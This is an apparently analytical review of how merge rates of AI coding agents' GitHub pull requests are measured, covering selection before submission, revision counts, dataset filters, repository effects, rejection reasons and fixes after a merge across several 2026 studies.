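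The merge rate for labelled Claude Code pull requests could be too low, if the most carefully reworked ones tend to lack the label. It could also be too high, if developers remove the label before submitting to projects they expect to be hostile to AI, because the labelled sample would then lean towards friendlier projects. It is hard to judge from the rejections how much such hostility matters, because nobody explained 59 of the 92.

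Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They write in their threats to validity that "Developers may modify the generated code before committing it" and may push the changes directly. They call text markers "brittle" and say that excluding open pull requests creates "a survival bias" because complex or controversial ones stay open longest.

The paper doesn't discuss outputs that developers threw away before any commit, which is probably the largest gap. It also doesn't consider how dropping the 176 might have changed the merge rate. It treats unlabelled AI code mainly as a contaminant of the human sample, where it would make the two groups look more alike, and not as missing from the Claude Code sample. But it recommends that future researchers record the whole process from the first prompt to the merge decision, which would fill most of these gaps.

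### Counting commits to measure revision

Watanabe and colleagues used commit counts to estimate how many merged pull requests had been revised first. They treated a merged pull request with one commit as accepted without revision, and counted any later commits as revisions. By this measure, 261 of Claude Code's 475 merged pull requests were accepted unchanged and 214 were revised. A stricter success rate, the share of closed pull requests that projects merged with a single commit, would be 46% for Claude Code and 53% for the human pull requests.

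The revisions were often substantial. In the median revised Claude Code pull request, the later commits changed 94% as many lines as the first commit. The figure for human pull requests was higher, at 121%. The developers also revised 41.5% of their own merged pull requests, so the agent's revision rate of 45.1% is close to normal for them.

Two researchers read the later commits in all 214 pull requests and sorted them by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per pull request. They found bug fixes in 102 (47.7% of the 214, and about a fifth of all merged pull requests), documentation changes in 62, restructuring in 58 and style corrections in 50. In one case, a developer changed failed file operations from warnings to fatal errors because the program might otherwise have continued with corrupted data. The researchers initially agreed on only 64% of the labels, so these counts are approximate.

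Claude was credited as co-author of later commits in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests (41.1%), so the 214 shouldn't all be read as cases where a human had to repair its work. Overall, it was credited on 298 of the 873 later commits, and the other 575 may include more of its work, since not every commit it helps with carries a credit. The number of commits also doesn't show how much effort the developer spent. Asking Claude to "fix the failing test" takes much less effort than finding and correcting the bug by hand, but the commit count is the same.

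Some later commits updated or extended the code rather than repairing it. One changed a version number from "3.0.0-alpha01" to "3.0.0-alpha02" for a new release. Another extended a code-review feature to handle comments that span several lines. The developers may not have asked for these changes when the agent did its work, though Watanabe and colleagues present them as things it missed.

Counting every commit after the first as a revision can also overstate how much was revised, because a pull request may already contain several commits when it opens. If Claude committed its work in three steps and the developer submitted all three together, the measure records two revisions although nobody had revised anything. The measure can miss revisions too, because Git lets a developer replace the original commit with a corrected version, which leaves only one commit in the pull request.

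Edits made before the first commit are the hardest to detect. If a developer spends an hour fixing Claude's code and then commits the result once, the pull request is wrongly counted as accepted without revision. If another developer lets Claude commit after every step and changes nothing, the pull request is wrongly counted as revised. Claude Code users work on their own machines, where programmers ordinarily test and correct code before committing it, so these undetected edits can't be rare. The 54.9% is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for the share of merged pull requests that needed no human edits.

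*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined who wrote each commit in merged pull requests in AIDev from repositories with at least 500 stars, including 130 pull requests from Claude Code. Half of the 130 had three or more commits. On average, the agent was credited with 57.1% of the commits in a pull request, and in 40.0% of the pull requests it was credited with all of them. Both figures are minimums because the study counted commits not marked as the agent's as human. At most 60% of these pull requests therefore had a human-written commit, and the true share could be much lower. The study could not detect human edits inside commits credited to Claude.

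*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* includes a sample of merged pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. None of the Claude Code pull requests in the sample, of which there were only about eight, showed a round of feedback or a commit from a reviewer. This doesn't contradict the 45.1%, because the sample is small and an author's own follow-up commits don't count as a reviewer's.

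A high commit count is still a warning sign, whether an agent or a person wrote the commits. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett also tracked merged pull requests from five agents for 30 days to see whether a later pull request had to fix them. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for the number of files changed, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

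Those later fixes are also revisions, and a count that stops at the merge leaves them out. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed a fix for 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests. In repositories with both agentic and human pull requests, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agentic ones. The 4.5% is probably too low, because they looked only for fixes that touched one of the same files within 30 days. They could follow only 63 Claude Code pull requests for the full period and found fixes for two. These numbers are too small to show whether Claude Code's merged code needs more repair than other agents' code.

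## Comparing five agents when each submits at a different stage

Most published rankings of coding agents come from the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built it by searching GitHub for pull requests from five agents. They identified Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", Devin by its bot account, and Claude Code by a line crediting Claude as co-author. By 22 June 2025 the search had found 456,535 pull requests. Codex accounted for 90% of them, although OpenAI had released it only five weeks earlier. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, extended the collection to 1 August 2025, bringing the total to 932,791 pull requests.

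Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail*, ranked the agents by merge rate on AIDev's 33,596 curated pull requests, counting open pull requests as not merged. Codex came first, with 18,004 of 21,799 merged, and Copilot came last, with 2,139 of 4,970.

| Agent | All tasks | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation | Tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
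| Codex | 82.59% | 81% | 82% | 92% | 84% | 80% |
| Cursor | 65.22% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 59.04% | 57% | 57% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Devin | 53.76% | 54% | 43% | 71% | 50% | 57% |
| Copilot | 43.04% | 38% | 42% | 61% | 37% | 48% |

Claude Code's figures for tests and refactoring are based on 6 and 26 pull requests, respectively. Its overall rate is far below the 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found among closed pull requests in a different sample.

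The mix of task types explains none of the 40-point gap between Codex's merge rate and Copilot's. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and only 20% of Codex's, but Copilot trailed Codex by at least 20 points in every category with more than five pull requests. If Copilot had kept its own merge rate for each type of task but had received Codex's mix of tasks, its overall rate would have been 42.6%, slightly lower than it really was. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found a similar gap in average rates across task types, 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. These categories are broad, though. A one-word correction and a week's debugging both count as fixes, so Copilot may still have had harder tasks within each category.

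Pooling the agents can also distort comparisons between tasks. Four of the five agents had at least as high a merge rate for bug fixes as for new features. But across all agents, Ehsani and colleagues list fixes among the least successful tasks, with 64% merged, and their counts imply about 71% for features. The pooled rate is lower for fixes partly because Copilot and Devin, which had the lowest merge rates overall, submitted 40% of the fixes but only 25% of the features.

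### When each product opened a pull request

In 2025, Copilot's agent opened a draft pull request as soon as somebody assigned it a task, and then worked in it. Li and colleagues could therefore measure the time Copilot took from opening the pull request to finishing the work, and the median was 12.8 minutes. Nobody could read the code before Copilot opened the pull request, and a task that went badly still left a pull request behind.

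Codex's web version reversed this order by showing the user the finished changes first and creating a pull request only when the user pressed a "Create PR" button. In the blog post *How to Create a Draft PR with OpenAI's Codex (Web)* on hamy.xyz, a programmer complains that the button opened a normal pull request and immediately asked whole teams to review what was "typically a half-baked solution". Users could therefore screen Codex's work in private, but at least one submitted unfinished work to keep improving it.

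Claude Code's users could also screen its work, since it ran on their own machines. Cursor and Devin are harder to place. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes Cursor, like Codex and Claude Code, as a tool that developers invoke directly, while Devin takes tasks through Slack or a web interface. But Chung and Hassan (2026) found in *Collaborator or Assistant* that an agent's account made the first commit in at least 96% of pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while a person's account did so in more than 95% of those from Codex and Claude Code. By that measure, Cursor belongs with Copilot. Neither classification shows how much of the code a developer had read before the pull request opened.

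All the AIDev pull requests discussed here predate GitHub's change of March 2026, which lets Copilot's users screen its work in private too.

### How equally good agents could end up 40 points apart

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and each produces 43 results that reviewers would merge, so both have an end-to-end success rate of 43%. The first agent opens a pull request for every task, so its merge rate is also 43%. But the second agent's users read all 100 results first, discard 48 bad ones and open pull requests for the other 52, including all 43 good ones, so its merge rate is 83% (43 out of 52). Ehsani and colleagues found almost exactly these merge rates for Copilot and Codex.

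Because Copilot opened a pull request for nearly every task, its real merge rate of 43% should be close to its end-to-end success rate. The merge rate may be slightly lower, since a developer could close a bad draft and assign the same task again, and some open pull requests may have merged later. Codex's end-to-end success rate is its merge rate of 82.59% multiplied by the share of tasks for which its users opened a pull request, which OpenAI hasn't published. Codex's end-to-end rate is higher than Copilot's only if that share is above about 52%.

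It is hard to say whether Codex's submission rate was above or below 52%. Atlassian's engineers, who also read the code first, raised pull requests for only 25% of the issues for which HULA had generated code. But Codex ran on a newer and stronger model, and many of its users were probably working on their own projects, where opening a pull request takes up nobody else's time. A submission rate of 80% would be plausible, and would mean that Codex succeeded on 66% of its tasks.

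Codex's pull requests merge quickly, which fits with developers screening the code privately before submitting it. In repositories with more than 500 stars, Li and colleagues found that Codex's accepted pull requests took a median of 18 minutes to merge, compared with 3.9 hours for those from humans and 17.2 hours for Copilot's. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were resolved without a recorded review step, while 90.3% of Copilot's went through one. A developer who has already read the code in Codex has less reason to wait for a review. But easy changes and projects with relaxed rules would produce the same pattern.

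Leaving out drafts partly corrects for agents submitting at different stages. A chart reproduced by Willison shows that by October 2025, PRarena was reporting two success rates each for Copilot and Codex, labelled "Ready" and "All". If "Ready" excludes drafts, it removes the Copilot tasks that developers looked at and abandoned. That makes Copilot's record more like Codex's, but only by dropping many of Copilot's failures. Codex's discarded results are still missing, so neither rate measures success per task.

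### What the filters do to the ranking

The gap also depends on which pull requests researchers count. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, which also uses AIDev, Codex's merge rate is 71.0% (2,834 of 3,989) and Copilot's is 58.7% (839 of 1,429), so the gap is 12 points instead of 40. Cursor has the highest rate at 71.4%, and Devin replaces Copilot as the lowest at 53.6%.

Unlike Ehsani and colleagues' study, that one left out open pull requests, required repositories to have at least 500 stars instead of more than 100, and removed pull requests on which only bots had commented. The table adds two other analyses of AIDev. The second row is the first row's sample without open pull requests, calculated from the percentages that Li and colleagues published.

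| Study | Stars | Open pull requests | Review required | Codex | Copilot | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Over 500 | Counted as unmerged | None | 65.3% | 38.2% | 27 |
| The same sample, closed only | Over 500 | Excluded | None | 75.4% | 54.3% | 21 |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Over 100 | Counted as unmerged | None | 82.6% | 43.0% | 40 |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 500 or more | Excluded | Bot-only reviews removed | 71.0% | 58.7% | 12 |
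| Pinna and colleagues | Over 100 | Excluded | Review or comment by another account | 77.9% | 68.0% | 10 |

Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's success rate more than Codex's. In the June 2025 sample, 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, compared with 13% of Codex's. Copilot's agent had been available for only about a month, and its abandoned drafts stay open until somebody closes them. Abandoned Codex results never become pull requests. Excluding open pull requests moves Copilot from last place to fourth, ahead of Devin.

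In the larger curated set, it is harder to tell how many Copilot pull requests were open. Chung and Hassan found no merge or closing event for 2,107 of them, but the data collection had cut off 1,334 of these records at 30 events. If the other 773 were open, Copilot's merge rate among closed pull requests was about 51%. Mistakenly counting all 2,107 as open would raise it to 75%. For Codex, excluding every record without a merge or closing event raises the rate only to 86%. Open pull requests therefore seem to account for about five points of the 40-point gap between the two agents.

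Repository size also affects merge rates. The combined rate for all five agents was 71.5% in the set that Ehsani and colleagues used and 61.3% among closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. Excluding open pull requests can only raise a merge rate, so the higher star threshold must have lowered it by at least ten points. Part of that drop reflects a smaller share of pull requests from Codex, but Codex's own rate also fell. Removing the pull requests with only bot comments then raised the combined rate slightly, to 63.1%.

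No single filter accounts for the fall from 40 points to 12. The studies don't report each agent's rate after each step, and their samples end at different dates, so these figures show only roughly how much each filter contributed.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* calls the pull requests left after its filter "human-reviewed", but that label is probably too broad. The filter removed only 11% of the closed pull requests, whereas *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that about 60% of the full curated set had no review or comment from another account. The filter probably removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed and kept many that nobody had reviewed.

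Pinna and colleagues required outside review, which is a stricter test, but what counts as outside review differs between agents. Copilot's pull requests come from a bot account, so a comment from the developer who assigned the task is enough. Codex's come from the developer's own account, so a second person or a bot has to comment. After all their filters, Pinna and colleagues kept 44% of Copilot's curated pull requests and 9% of Codex's. Some of that difference may come from their other requirements. Still, the Codex pull requests that remained had received unusually close review.

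### Who submits, and to which repository

The same difference in accounts affects statistical models of why pull requests merge. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used 64 features to predict whether the curated pull requests merged. Features of the submitter accounted for 76% of the model's explanatory power. The main one was whether the same account submitted and merged the pull request, which was true of 77.5% of merged agentic pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

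When the submitting and merging accounts matched, the odds of a merge were 5,419 times as high. A ratio that large suggests that the feature partly restates the outcome, because a pull request that nobody merged may have no merging account to match. The feature also differs between products, because a developer can submit and merge Codex's work from one account, while someone other than Copilot's bot has to merge Copilot's. This probably helps explain why the model predicts outcomes better for Codex than for Copilot, scoring 0.997 and 0.775 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

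An agent's history with a project is also associated with its merge rate. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 agent-written fixes for performance problems such as slow code or wasted memory. Among closed fixes, the merge rate rose from 31–37% where the agent had the weakest record of earlier merges in the repository to 70% where it had the strongest. The rate also rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agentic pull requests that the repository had already merged increased. The researchers found no difference in merge rates by the kind of problem fixed or by whether the agent had added tests.

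An agent that writes good code for a project will accumulate merges there, so some of the effect of an agent's record must reflect quality. Fully adjusting for that record could remove a real difference between agents along with the bias. Performance fixes are a small and difficult category, so these percentages may not hold for other work.

For agentic pull requests in general, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* estimates that 27% of the variation in rejection lies between repositories, compared with 13% for human pull requests in the same repositories. The estimates come from a logistic model that adjusts for the size of the change and several features of the repository. They imply that in a repository one standard deviation stricter than average, the odds of rejection are about three times as high as in an average repository for an agent's pull request, and about twice as high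 for a person's. An agent with a 70% merge rate in an average repository would have a rate of about 44% in the stricter one with the same code.

Owners or members of the project launched 44% of the agentic pull requests in the matched repositories. Adjusting for the role of the developer who launched the agent removed only about a tenth of the variation between repositories.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development*, adjusted the agents' merge rates for the repositories that received their work. They studied closed pull requests in Python repositories with at least 100 stars. Their model adds up three influences on the log-odds of a merge:

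log-odds of a merge = baseline + agent + period + repository

The repository term accounts for some projects merging a larger share of pull requests than others, regardless of the agent. The model then estimates how each agent would do in a typical repository. Each agent's raw rate below covers repositories where it submitted at least two pull requests.

| Agent | Merged, of those closed | Raw merge rate | Adjusted merge rate |
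|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 151 of 191 | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 5,402 of 5,954 | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 284 of 521 | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 856 of 1,218 | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 508 of 1,346 | 37.7% | 43.0% |

The adjustment moves Codex from first place to second, which suggests that much of its raw lead came from projects that merge most agent pull requests. Its lead over Copilot shrinks from 20 points to 14 but remains statistically significant. Claude Code's lead over Codex isn't significant, and Claude Code's figures come from only 22 repositories.

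Even this model can't fully separate an agent from the projects that use it. At most 39 of the 309 repositories had at least two pull requests from each of two or more agents, so there were few chances to compare agents within the same project. The adjustment also covers only submitted pull requests, so it can't correct for Codex results that users discarded without submitting.

### The newest rates

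The study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues appeared in July 2026, but its pull requests end on 20 November 2025. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks public repositories, has more recent rates. Its snapshot from 9 June 2026 gives merge rates of 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex, 80.5% for Copilot, 66.4% for Cursor and 61.3% for Devin, in what the tracker calls a "settled window".

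Copilot's rate is nearly twice the 43% that Ehsani and colleagues reported, and its gap to Codex is seven points instead of 40, but these rates aren't comparable with those of 2025. Amplifying uses a different set of repositories and a different method of identifying agents, and it warns that some of its counts can vary by 30 to 40% between runs. Its rates also appear to cover only pull requests that had time to reach an outcome, whereas Ehsani and colleagues counted open ones as unmerged.

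GitHub also changed Copilot between the two measurements. If Copilot still succeeded on 43% of its tasks, and users now discarded the worst 47% of results without opening a pull request, its merge rate would be about 81% with no improvement in the code. The models behind Copilot have improved since mid-2025, so better code probably explains some of the rise, but the merge rates don't show how much.

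Amplifying also checked 230 merged pull requests from May and June 2026 for a human reviewer other than the author. 78.3% of Copilot's had one, as did 38.7% of Codex's. Claude Code had the highest merge rate of the five agents and the lowest share with a human reviewer, 33.3%. This measure also depends on which account submits the pull request, because a developer who reviews a pull request from Copilot's bot account counts as a reviewer, while one who reads Codex's work before submitting it from their own account counts as the author.

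### What like-for-like comparisons can still show

A defender of merge rates could reply that these problems mostly affect comparisons between products. If a product keeps opening pull requests at the same stage, as Copilot did until March 2026, a change of stage can't explain a trend in its merge rate. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%. Over the same period, new features grew by ten percentage points as a share of its work, which should, if anything, have made merging harder.

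This is better evidence that Devin improved than its position in any ranking. It isn't conclusive, because users may have learned which tasks suited Devin, and projects that disliked its work may have stopped using it. A linear trend explains only about a third of the week-to-week variation. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts and adjusted for the agent and the repository. Merge rates went from 65.4% in the first part to 67.7% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. But they pooled all five agents, which could have hidden a rise in Devin's rate alone.

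Comparing agents on the same type of task removes one source of bias, but it doesn't remove selection before submission, which matters most for Codex and Copilot. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 such comparisons, and six differences, five of them in bug fixes, remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The largest was between Codex, with 83.0% of its fixes merged, and Devin, with 45.6%. Ehsani and colleagues found almost the same gap with much looser filters, 82% against 43%, so it doesn't depend on one way of choosing pull requests. Selection could still explain it. If Devin's users submitted all of its fixes and Codex's users submitted only about half, the two agents would have fixed the same share of the bugs assigned to them.

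Agents with similar workflows should be easier to compare. Copilot and Devin both submit from bot accounts, so neither benefits from developers merging their own pull requests. Pinna and colleagues found Copilot significantly better than Devin at bug fixes, but Ehsani and colleagues, who included open pull requests and those without outside comments, found merge rates for fixes of 42% for Copilot and 43% for Devin.

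## What "merged" and "rejected" mean when the pull requests are read

A merge rate counts every merged pull request as a success for the agent and every rejected one as a failure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues tested that assumption by reading 717 closed pull requests from AIDev. Of the 353 rejected ones, only 126 showed clear signs that the agent had failed.

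### How the annotators sorted 717 pull requests

Two of the study's four annotators independently read each pull request, including its comments, commits and automated test results. They blamed the agent for a rejection if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. They classified the rejection as a workflow closure (the paper's term is "non-agentic failure") if the record showed some other reason, such as a duplicate, a long silence, or a pull request opened only as a test. If they found no reason, they labelled the rejection unknown.

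The annotators checked merged pull requests for help from reviewers, recording whether the agent had revised its code after feedback and whether a reviewer had added commits.

| Outcome | What the annotators found | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Clear failure by the agent | 126 | 35.7% |
| Rejected | Workflow reason | 110 | 31.2% |
| Rejected | No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |
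| Merged | No visible help from a reviewer | 288 | 79.1% |
| Merged | Agent revised the code after feedback | 28 | 7.7% |
| Merged | Reviewer added commits | 28 | 7.7% |
| Merged | Too little evidence to tell | 20 | 5.5% |

The annotators agreed almost completely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.90 for rejected pull requests and 1.0 for merged ones. A perfect score is unusual, but reviewers' comments and commits are recorded, which leaves little to interpret.

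High agreement shows that the annotators applied the rules consistently, but the rules are debatable. For instance, they classify inactivity as a workflow reason, but a developer may have stopped responding because the code was bad.

### Between 50% and 83% for the same pull requests

Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from 9,799 closed pull requests, of which projects had merged 6,179 and rejected 3,620. If the shares in the sample hold for all the rejections, about 1,292 were clear failures, 1,128 were workflow closures and 1,200 had no visible reason. The merge rate depends heavily on which of these count against the agent.

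| Counted as success | Counted as failure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merges | All rejections | 6,179 ÷ 9,799 | 63% |
| All merges | Clear failures and unexplained closures | 6,179 ÷ 8,671 | 71% |
| All merges | Clear failures only | 6,179 ÷ 7,471 | 83% |
| Merges with no visible help from a reviewer | Everything else | 4,889 ÷ 9,799 | 50% |

The 71%, 83% and 50% are extrapolated from a stratified sample that the researchers balanced across agents and repositories. The sample has almost exactly the same mix of agents as the full set, so the percentages don't need reweighting by agent. The 83% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

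The 83% rate excludes workflow closures and unexplained closures from the denominator, which in effect assumes that their code was as good as the rest. That is probably too generous, since developers have less reason to follow up on a pull request they don't think is very good. The 71% rate is probably too low because it counts every unexplained closure as the agent's fault. If the unexplained closures divide between failures and workflow reasons in the same proportion as the explained ones, the rate is 76%.

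The choice of which closures to count as failures also affects comparisons between agents. Counting only clear failures raises Devin's merge rate from 54% to about 83% and Codex's from 71% to about 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 17 points to about one. If unexplained closures count as failures too, the gap is about seven points. These estimates depend on only 37 clear failures by Devin and 54 by Codex, so they could easily be several points off.

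Part of Devin's jump occurs because Devin automatically closes its pull requests after a week without activity. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found that inactivity explained 35 of 109 rejected Devin pull requests and none of 109 from Copilot. Copilot's abandoned drafts tend to stay open, so a study of closed pull requests leaves them out but counts Devin's as rejections.

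Human merge rates would need the same correction. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 62.4% of rejected human pull requests, compared with 69.0% of rejected agentic ones. Projects had chosen somebody else's solution in 15.6% of the human cases and 9.2% of the agentic ones. Excluding workflow closures only for agents would therefore make agents look better relative to humans than they are.

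### Closures that aren't failures

The most detailed list of reasons comes from Ehsani and colleagues, who sampled 600 rejected pull requests. Of these, 38 were no longer accessible, which left 562 to classify:

- No human had engaged meaningfully with 228 of them before they closed.
- 142 were duplicates, because another pull request already did the same work.
- 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests.
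- 34 contained incorrect or incomplete code.
- 24 proposed something the project didn't want.
- 13 contained only set-up or test material. One had the title "testing DO NOT MERGE".
- The remaining 22 included misread tasks, ignored instructions, licensing problems and submissions to the wrong branch.

A duplicate pull request can contain good code. In one example, a maintainer closed a pull request because a later one had combined several related changes. Agents probably make duplicates more common, since a developer can easily ask for another version.

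People also open pull requests just to see what an agent will do. Nakashima and colleagues quote a developer who wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Such experiments made up 2.9% of the rejected agentic pull requests in their sample. The developer never planned to merge the code, so the rejection isn't evidence about its quality.

Two other teams read rejected bug fixes from AIDev. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 fixes by agents other than Codex, and *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 326 by all five agents. The table below sorts each team's categories into three groups. Technical faults, ignored instructions and agent outages count as clear failures, and all 228 pull requests without human engagement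 are in the last column.

| Study | Rejections classified | Clear failure | Another reason | No reason found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | 57% | 4% |

Clear failures are a minority in all four studies. The share without a known reason varies far more, from 4% to 49%, and reaches 69% in Nakashima's sample. Much of this variation seems to come from how much evidence the researchers examined. Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion. Alam and colleagues also read the code changes and followed links to the original issues, which took about 100 hours. They found that another pull request had solved the problem in 22.1% of cases.

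If the closures that Peralta and colleagues couldn't explain were like those in Alam's sample, about 39% of them would be clear failures, and the corrected merge rate would be about 78%. This estimate is only suggestive, because Alam's sample is all bug fixes and has a different mix of agents. Human judgement also varies between teams, and Abujadallah's two annotators disagreed on 93 of 306 cases (kappa 0.605).

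A more basic problem is that "resolved by another pull request" can hide a failure. Nadi describes a case in which Copilot edited 14 files to solve an issue. The developer closed the pull request without comment and then solved the issue in a new one that changed two files. Copilot's pull request contains no reason for the rejection, and a reader who followed the issue would classify it as superseded. But the developer may well have thought that Copilot's solution was far too complicated. Cases like this are the main reason to think that 83% is too high.

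### Code that enters the project by another route

Some code from rejected pull requests ends up in the project anyway. A maintainer can copy an agent's changes into a new commit, add it directly to the main code and close the pull request. GitHub then lists the pull request as closed without a merge.

Researchers once had serious trouble telling which pull requests had been merged. *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* (Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues, 2014) found that almost 40% of all pull requests didn't appear as merged although projects had merged them. Rejections make up 37% of Peralta's 9,799 pull requests, so an error that large could account for every rejection.

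The error now appears to be much smaller. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) studied GitHub issues with linked pull requests from both people and agents. A search of the projects' main code for traces of 707 unmerged pull requests found 20 whose changes might have been added without being recorded as merges. If 3% of the rejections in Peralta's data were also unrecorded merges, the merge rate would rise from 63% to 64%.

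That search excluded code that arrived through another merged pull request for the same issue, which may be the more common route for agents' work. In another of Nadi's examples, a developer closed Copilot's pull request and opened a new one containing all of Copilot's commits plus one more. Copilot's pull request counts as rejected in the merge rate, even though the developer kept all of its code. Developers can also keep only part of the code, or only the idea behind it.

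### One task, several pull requests

A developer who is dissatisfied with a pull request can also ask the agent to start again. Nadi found a developer who assigned the same issue to Copilot three times and got a new pull request each time. The project merged the third, although it repeated a naming mistake that the developer had already corrected in the first. Another developer gave Copilot nine rounds of feedback, closed the pull request and reassigned the issue. The project merged the second attempt after six more rounds.

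To count each such task only once, let *N* be the number of closed pull requests, *M* the number merged, and *d* the number of rejected ones that the agent later replaced with another pull request in the same dataset. If each task leads to at most one merge, then

success rate per task = *M* ÷ (*N* − *d*)

Projects merged 5,225 (69%) of the 7,581 closed Copilot pull requests in Nadi's dataset. If Copilot had replaced a tenth of the other 2,356 with new attempts, the success rate per task would be 71%. If it had replaced half, the rate would be 82%.

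Nobody has published *d* for this dataset. Nadi read 20 pull requests closely, eight of them unmerged. For four of those eight, Nadi found a later attempt at the same issue, two by Copilot and two by the developers. But Nadi chose the 20 to illustrate different patterns of work, so they can't be used to estimate how often an unmerged pull request is followed by another attempt.

Session logs alone may not solve the problem. In *AgentLogs*, a task typically has one branch and one pull request, so a reassigned issue presumably appears as a new task, and researchers would have to link the attempts by issue number. Dividing merges by sessions would be worse, because each later request from the developer starts another session on the same task.

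A rate per task is also incomplete, because it counts a task that merged at the third attempt the same as one that merged at the first. Maintainers had to look at all three pull requests, so a fair account of the agent's usefulness would also give the number of attempts.

### Help before the merge

Merged pull requests can include a good deal of human work. In Peralta's sample, reviewers visibly helped with 56 of the 364 merges, giving feedback in half of those cases and adding commits in the other half. The core of the change was usually sound, and reviewers mostly supplied missing tests, corrected the setup of automated checks or made the code follow the project's conventions.

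Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and only one of Codex's 167. Corrections by Codex's users count as the author's own, while the same corrections to Copilot's code count as a reviewer's, so these figures don't show that Codex's code needed less repair.

Nadi's Copilot sample is much larger, with 7,581 pull requests. All of them came from issues that developers had assigned to Copilot between August and November 2025, in repositories with at least 100 stars.

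| | No intervention | At least one intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 4,376 (58%) | 3,205 (42%) |
| Merged | 2,729 (62%) | 2,496 (78%) |
| Not merged | 1,647 (38%) | 709 (22%) |

The 58% without intervention can include pull requests in which a developer corrected the code, because Nadi counted an intervention only when a developer tagged Copilot in a comment and so set it to work again. Developers had added their own commits to 38% of the 2,729 merged pull requests in this group.

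That leaves about 1,700 merged pull requests that Copilot finished without a request for changes or a commit from a developer. They make up about 32% of the merges. Copilot's merge rate in these data is therefore 69%, while it completed about 22% of all 7,581 pull requests unaided.

The 22% figure understates the success rate, because many interventions had little to do with mistakes. In one case, the developer had asked for a version update and then decided to add integration tests as well. Nadi read 12 pull requests in which developers had intervened, and found 36 interventions. Eight supplied requirements missing from the issue, and another eight suggested a different design. Only 12 asked for a bug fix or told Copilot that it had misunderstood or not finished the task.

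Most interventions also required less work than the original task. In these pull requests, Copilot took an average of 41 steps on its first attempt and 20 after the first intervention. The median pull request with any intervention had two rounds of feedback, though one had 25.

Pull requests with interventions merged more often than those without, 78% compared with 62%. The 16-point difference is probably not all due to feedback, because developers are more likely to give feedback on a pull request they think is worth saving.

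### Fixes after the merge

Even a merged pull request that nobody had to correct may not solve the problem. Mahmud and colleagues cite one labelled "Fixes #2617", whose author wrote that it "does not fix the slowness in itself." Among 536 issues with at least one merged pull request, they found 60 that no merged pull request had fixed.

That 11% overstates the problem because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Across all the issues they collected, they estimate that a merged pull request claiming to fix an issue was the main fix 96% of the time. They judged this from discussions and records, without running the code.

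Other merged changes do what they should but introduce a fault that somebody later has to repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such repairs in the 30 days after each merge. They found that after 22.9% of agents' merges, a later pull request with a "fix" label changed at least one of the same files. Most of these overlaps were coincidences or related work, so two annotators and then a language model checked whether each later pull request fixed something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the model's positive answers and found that 54 were right.

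Over the same period, the researchers confirmed fixes for 74 of 2,012 agentic merges (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within the same repositories, the odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance but could be small. Developers may also have given agents different tasks from the ones they kept for themselves, and the comparison didn't adjust for this.

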